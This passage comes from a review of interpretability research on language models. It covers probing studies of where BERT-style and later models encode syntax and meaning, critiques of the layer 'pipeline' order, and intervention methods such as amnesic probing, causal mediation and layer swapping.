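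Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA by using minimum description length probing on each layer separately. They reported compression, the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. On dependencies, BERT reached its highest compression, 15.3, at layer 8, and XLNet reached 14.1 at layer 6. At the last layer, compression was 11.1 for BERT, 7.3 for XLNet and 13.6 for ELECTRA. They suggested that the training objectives explain this difference, because BERT and XLNet must recover the identity of words at the top of the network, which makes less use of context, while ELECTRA needs context there to judge whether a word is out of place. The hypothesis is reasonable, but this comparison can't confirm it because it covers only three models, which differ in several ways.

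They also computed a centre of gravity for each task, using compression instead of the mixing weights. XLNet's centres were earlier than BERT's, and ELECTRA's were later. The shifts can be small. For dependencies, the layer-by-layer figures give a centre of about 6.5 for BERT and 6.1 for XLNet. The measure is insensitive because even the embeddings compress the labels several times over, which pulls the centres towards 6, the value for equal compression at every layer. The steep fall in compression in XLNet's upper layers is stronger evidence that the models differ.

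None of this directly contradicts the pipeline order, because every task could shift to lower layers while the order stays the same. It does mean that an absolute position found in BERT, such as syntax around layers 6 to 9, may not hold in a model with the same number of layers but a different training objective.

### The distance between words

Coreference might come late in BERT because it involves meaning, or just because a pronoun is often far from the name it refers to. Slobodkin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations, using BERT-base and all the pipeline paper's tasks except part-of-speech tagging. They defined the context length of an example as the distance from the start of its earliest span to the end of its latest one. This is the length of the name for a named entity, and the distance between a word and its head for a dependency.

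When they included examples with longer and longer contexts, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. An average over a dataset therefore reflects how many long examples it contains, and this can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short contexts and 5 for long ones, while named entities have 4 and 6. Dependencies come earlier in both cases. But if 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the named entity examples are short, the averages are 4.8 for dependencies and 4.2 for named entities, so dependencies appear to come later.

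The same reversal can occur in the real data. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of context lengths, but a higher one when the researchers compared dependencies of length 9 or more with named entities of length 3 to 5.

To correct for this, they calculated what the gap between two tasks would be if both had the same mix of context lengths:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_{c} \big( \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1] \big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

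NDE stands for natural direct effect, a quantity from causal analysis. The sum runs over the ranges of context length c. The bracket is the difference between the two tasks' expected layers within a range, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples in that range. In the invented example, giving dependencies the same context lengths as entities lowers the dependencies' average layer from 4.8 to 3.2, which puts them a full layer before entities.

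This correction reversed the order of some pairs of tasks. One gap, initially about 0.03 of a layer or less, grew by 1.24 layers, becoming more than 50 times as large. Another shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%. By choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

Varying context length can produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, or about 4%, and many of those 196 require datasets unlike any natural text. The measured order therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of BERT, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Holding context length constant can even support the order, because dependencies then come before named entities, as they do in the published abstract of the pipeline paper.

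### Late or merely spread out

Niu and colleagues tested how well each of the pipeline paper's two measures correlated with the positions of the eight tasks in the pipeline. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer and 0.319 for the centre of gravity of the mixing weights. With so few tasks, the second correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). This weakens the pipeline paper's claim that the trend was consistent across both measures. The second correlation is probably low partly because Niu and colleagues placed proto-roles and relation classification last, while these tasks' near-uniform mixing weights put their centres of gravity close to the middle of the network.

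The high correlation is also hard to interpret. For every task, the largest differential score falls within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it falls in the first, so a later expected layer may mean only that the remaining gains are more spread out. Suppose one task gains 10 points at layer 1 and nothing afterwards, while another gains the same 10 points and then one point at each of the next 23 layers. Their expected layers are 1 and about 9.4, although both make their biggest gain at layer 1. Niu and colleagues found that the spread of the differential scores tracks the pipeline order almost as closely as the expected layer does (absolute correlation 0.869). In their view, the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread most evenly.

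Niu and colleagues also called averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy because the numbers are ordinal. Layer 2 comes after layer 1, but the step between them may not equal the step from layer 21 to layer 22. The objection is correct in principle, but it affects only some comparisons. If one task has achieved a smaller share of its total gain than another by every layer, it comes later however the layers are spaced. Niu and colleagues built a measure that uses only the ranking of the differential scores, and its absolute correlation with the pipeline order was still 0.793 (p = 0.02). They stressed that this is weaker than the 0.869 for spread, but with eight tasks the difference is too small to decide between the two explanations.

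### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns where to look among both the layers and the words of a sentence. The pipeline paper used one set of mixing weights per task for all sentences. GridLoc computes new weights for every sentence:

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\text{token}} \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad \hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{t} a_t^{(\ell)}\, h_t^{(\ell)}$$

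$$b = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{h}^{(0)}, \ldots, w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{h}^{(L)}\big), \qquad \tilde{h} = \sum_{\ell} b_\ell\, \hat{h}^{(\ell)}$$

At each layer ℓ, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors $H^{(\ell)}$ and computes a score for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weighted average of the vectors, $\hat{h}^{(\ell)}$, represents the sentence at that layer. The probe then weights the layers in the same way and passes their weighted average, $\tilde{h}$, to a classifier. Researchers can see which layer got the most weight for a given sentence and which token got the most weight at each layer.

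They ran GridLoc on BERT-base using the SentEval tasks, with 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training per seed. This choice of model and tasks makes the experiment a direct test of Jawahar's claim. It is a less direct test of the pipeline paper, which used spans rather than whole sentences and concentrated on BERT-large.

Again, surface tasks drew on lower layers, and syntactic and semantic tasks were hard to tell apart by layer. Kendall's τ was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The most heavily weighted layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. This variation depended partly on the random seed, and changing the seed reduced the standard deviation on bigram shift from 2.16 to 0.78.

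Some of that instability may come from the probe rather than from BERT. If several layers contain the same information, a probe can do equally well with any of them, and its starting values may determine which one it uses.

The weights on words were much steadier. At nearly every layer, the probe's weights were concentrated on the verb or its ending for tense, and on the subject for subject number. For tree depth, however, prepositions got most attention around layer 3 on average, verbs around layer 5 and nouns around layer 7. Niu and colleagues took this as evidence that part-of-speech information, which belongs to a single stage of the pipeline, occupies different layers. A narrower reading seems safer, because the weights show where the vectors of prepositions help to predict tree depth, and BERT may represent the fact that a word is a preposition elsewhere.

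Tenney and colleagues conceded in 2019 that semantic information is spread across layers and that individual sentences can depart from the order. Rogers and colleagues thought the spread was to be expected, since meaning permeates all language. The variation that GridLoc found between sentences extends an exception the pipeline paper had allowed. The 2019 concessions don't resolve the objections about context length and the expected layer, which concern the averages used to establish the order.

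### The order in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed the layers of 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to recover a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense, in six languages. Lemmas were easiest to recover from the first layers. With a linear classifier, accuracy on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, fell from about 0.9 at the bottom to 0.3 at the top. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at almost every layer in most of the languages, with Turkish somewhat lower.

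The result for inflection makes it harder to describe layers as separate stages. Information about grammatical form is available in the lower layers, as the pipeline order would suggest, but it remains available in the higher ones. A task with an early expected layer can therefore be just as easy to solve using the top layers.

That study didn't test the pipeline order. In October 2025, Li and Subramani posted a new version, *Echoes of BERT*, with eight English tasks. They reported that the hierarchy holds across 25 models, with syntax in the early layers, named entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. For the version published at the ACL conference in 2026, they returned to the title *Model Internal Sleuthing* and again named lexical identity and inflection as its subject. The claim that modern models follow the pipeline order therefore rests on the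 October 2025 version, and citing the paper as *Model Internal Sleuthing* refers readers to different experiments.

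## Belinkov's survey and the move from probing to intervention

The dispute over BERT's layers concerns where a probe can find linguistic information, but Tenney and colleagues had warned in the pipeline paper that probing can't show whether the model uses that information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) turned their warning into a general objection to the method. His survey, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2022, became the standard reference on the weaknesses of probing.

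### Belinkov's objection

Researchers train a probe after the model's training has ended, without reference to the model's own task. A high probe score therefore shows that the model's vectors correlate with the labels, but the model might make the same predictions without the information the probe detects.

Belinkov had evidence that this can happen. With Ravichander and Hovy, he had trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so that the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. He also reported contrasting evidence from Lovering and colleagues, who included Tenney's co-author Ellie Pavlick. They found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract, as measured by description length.

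Belinkov's survey treats Tenney's work fairly favourably. It cites the edge-probing paper for its baselines, the context-free word vectors and the randomised network. It also mentions the work of Michael, Botha and Tenney as an isolated attempt to avoid choosing the labels in advance. The version accepted in September 2021 doesn't cite the pipeline paper, so Belinkov's objection applies to the layer order only by implication.

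The remedy he discussed is intervention: change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### Correcting a model with a probe

Shortly before BERT appeared, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had done this in *Under the Hood* with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They studied how it makes a verb agree with its subject, which is difficult when another noun comes between them, as in "the price of the tickets rises".

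They trained probes to predict the verb's number (singular or plural) from the network's internal states. Just after the network processed the subject, they compared each probe's prediction with the correct answer and shifted the states slightly to reduce the probe's error. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. The share of sentences in which it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

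The first gain was only three of 41 ordinary sentences. The second, 18 of 369, is more reliable. The researchers supplied the correct answer, so the network could not have improved this way by itself. Even so, if the probes had picked up patterns the network does not use, shifting the states along those patterns should have had little effect on the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features that a model uses.

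### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the information out instead. Their procedure for BERT-base has four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the model's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the part that the classifier relied on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its part too. Continue until a classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
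4. Pass the stripped vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how many words it still gets right.

If the classifier relies on a single direction *w*, the second step replaces each vector *h* with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Every vector now has a value of zero along *w*, so the classifier can no longer tell tokens apart. With more than two labels, each round removes as many directions as there are labels, so eighteen rounds with 41 dependency labels remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base's vectors.

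Removing so many directions could ruin word prediction whichever property was targeted, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the top layer. Before any removal, word prediction accuracy is about 94% because BERT's input includes the words it is predicting.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After random removal (%) | After targeted removal (%) |
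|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

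The evidence that the model uses a property is clearest for parts of speech. Removing the coarse categories lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about four for removing random directions. When the researchers restored the correct categories as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the loss came mainly from the missing categories.

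Elazar and colleagues also concluded that dependency information is important for word prediction. The evidence for this is much weaker, because removing random directions harms prediction nearly as much as removing dependency information does.

The results for phrase boundaries support Belinkov's objection. A probe detects these boundaries far better than chance, yet removing them slightly improves word prediction. BERT may still have used them in its lower layers, before the removal. In a second experiment, the researchers masked each word, as in BERT's training. Word prediction then fell by 0.8 points when they removed phrase starts and 1.5 points when they removed phrase ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points when they removed random directions instead.

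Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the loss in word prediction (Spearman's ρ = 0.085, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to establish much, especially when the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738.

The masked experiment also showed that BERT relies on parts of speech more to predict function words than to predict nouns. Without the coarse part-of-speech categories, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. It often predicted content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

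Belinkov contrasted this study with that of Giulianelli and colleagues, who found a case in which a probe had identified information that the model used. The two are compatible, because this study found only that this isn't always so.

### Which layers need the information

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run, and compared the drop in word-prediction performance with the drop from random removal. They presented this as a test of the pipeline paper, although they used BERT-base rather than BERT-large.

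When the words were visible, as in the pipeline paper, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered the score most at layer 11, by 41 points. Removing named-entity information also had its largest effect there, a drop of 31 points. The part-of-speech result conflicts with a simple reading of the pipeline, in which the model processes parts of speech early.

Elazar and colleagues argued that their method identifies the layers responsible for processing a property, whereas the pipeline paper showed where the property is easy to extract. Their claim is too strong, because their own measurements show that BERT can rebuild much of what they removed. When they removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of normal accuracy. When they removed it from the higher layers, the shortfall was 17 to 46 points. Layer 11 may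 therefore look important partly because only one layer remains to rebuild the information. The experiment shows where removing the information does the most harm, which may be well above the layer that first computed it.

The pattern was different with masked words. Coarse parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, named entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Parts of speech came before phrases, as in the pipeline paper, but the losses for phrase boundaries were small and the peak at layer 12 doesn't fit that order.

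The method also leaves in place any information that a linear classifier cannot find, and it removes anything that correlates with the information it targets. Elazar and colleagues therefore advised caution about causal conclusions, including their own.

### Tracing an effect through the model

Researchers can also intervene on a model without starting from a probe. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from medical statistics, where a drug may affect a patient both directly and through a side effect. In their study, a change of wording takes the place of the drug, and parts of the model are the possible intermediaries.

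Their subject was gender bias in GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. For an unfinished sentence *u*, they measured

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{he} \mid u)}{p(\text{she} \mid u)}$$

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so *y* is about 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so *y* is about 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

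To find out how much of this passes through a component *z*, such as a single neuron, the researchers ran the model on the "nurse" sentence but gave *z* the value it has in the "man" sentence. The indirect effect is the resulting proportional change in *y*, averaged over many sentences:

$$\mathrm{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y(u \text{ with } z \text{ set to its "man" value})}{y(u)} - 1\right]$$

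The direct effect is the reverse: the model reads "man" while *z* keeps its "nurse" value. (Slobodkin and colleagues later adapted this quantity to correct for context length.)

Vig and colleagues also tested attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by changing "she" to "he" in sentences where the pronoun was ambiguous. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, which made the total easier to match. For individual neurons, the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer. So even for one kind of behaviour, the layers with the strongest effects depend on the type of component.

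Mediation shows directly that a component affects the output, which a probe cannot do, but it needs pairs of inputs that isolate the distinction being studied. Such pairs are easy to write for gender or number but much harder for something like the full structure of a sentence.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Later work applied interventions to whole layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

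A strict pipeline should not tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers this well, because each stage would need the output of the one before it. However, each swap moves a layer by only one place. In a model with dozens of layers, a broad order from syntax to meaning could survive that, so the result is mainly evidence against sharply separated stages. The measure is also coarse, since a model can often predict the next word without fully analysing the sentence.

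From these results and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

- In the first, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers.
- In the second, it builds up features of the context, which earlier studies suggest become less syntactic and more semantic with depth.
- From about halfway, it turns these features into predictions of the next word.
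- At the end, it sharpens the prediction by suppressing unlikely candidates.

They called the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy, and noted that individual tokens may follow a different course. The move from syntax to semantics resembles the pipeline order, but it takes up only one of the four stages. The last two stages concern how the model produces output, which the edge-probing tasks don't measure.

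### Do probe scores predict grammatical behaviour?

If models use the syntax that probes find, those with better probe scores might also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

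Their main probe was Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe. It is trained to find a projection of the vectors in which the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the syntax tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links it recovers. Across the 32 models, a probe score ten points higher was associated with a BLiMP result only 1.3 points higher, a relationship that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Two other syntax probes were no better at predicting BLiMP results.

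The scores of these two tree-distance probes correlated significantly with only one of BLiMP's 13 groups of phenomena, agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and their antecedents. Agarwal and colleagues doubted even that result, because the scores of a control probe trained on word meaning also correlated highly with one of the benchmark's grammatical tasks. They then checked, for some of the hardest items, whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's on only 40% to 60% of the sentence pairs.

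This is good evidence against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence about whether any given model uses syntax, because the study compares models without intervening in them. A model might use its syntactic information on most sentences and fail on BLiMP's difficult ones for some other reason.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probes and behaviour on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is, so choosing the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. On sentences like the second, a small version of the Qwen3 model answered only 25% of questions correctly, while a linear probe on its vectors reached 90%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to have chosen the nearest noun even though its vectors contained enough information to do better. A version with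 14 billion parameters still chose the right paraphrase for only 58% of these sentences, while the probe reached 100%.

The study used only 48 sentences in three languages, half of them of the "promise" type. Lu and colleagues reported the best probe over all layers and several choices of input, which favours the probe. They also tried activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. The results suggested that in models trained to follow instructions, the layer that matters for the output comes about ten layers after the one where the probe does best. They called this causal evidence preliminary. If it holds up, the layer where a probe does best is a poor guide to where a model uses the information.

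### How much of this goes back to Tenney

Some of the influence is documented. Elazar and colleagues said they set out to test the pipeline paper. Vig and colleagues cited the pipeline paper for distinguishing studies of a model's structure from studies of its behaviour, and for the point that probing is disconnected from what a model predicts. They described their own method as combining the two kinds of study, which is close to what the pipeline paper had recommended, though the method came from research on causality.

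Tenney's link to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the components and computations behind a model's behaviour, is more distant. *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 history of the field, cited Tenney for the observation that lower layers encode local features. It credited the first use of activation patching, one of the field's main techniques, to 2020 papers by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, although a popular guide had attributed it to a 2022 paper. One of those 2020 papers cited Tenney for its motivation, which connects him indirectly to the technique.

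Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, and the researchers around him turned to language models in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they did not engage with the language researchers already pursuing similar goals, and often reinvented their methods. Similar ideas in the two literatures, such as the stages proposed by Lad and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other.

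In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Probing studies of bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, which they linked to Belinkov's criticism. The timing fits, but research on syntax in Transformer language models as a whole also peaked in 2022, and attention was moving from BERT to models that predict the next word. Intervention did not become the dominant method, as only 19% of the work they reviewed used it.

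Graichen and colleagues traced the popularity of probing to Hewitt and Manning's structural probe without mentioning edge probing. They cited Jawahar and colleagues as their example of a strict pipeline view and contrasted it with the gradual, overlapping change described by Niu and colleagues. However, their review covers only syntax, so it probably understates the influence of edge probing, since half of its tasks concern meaning.
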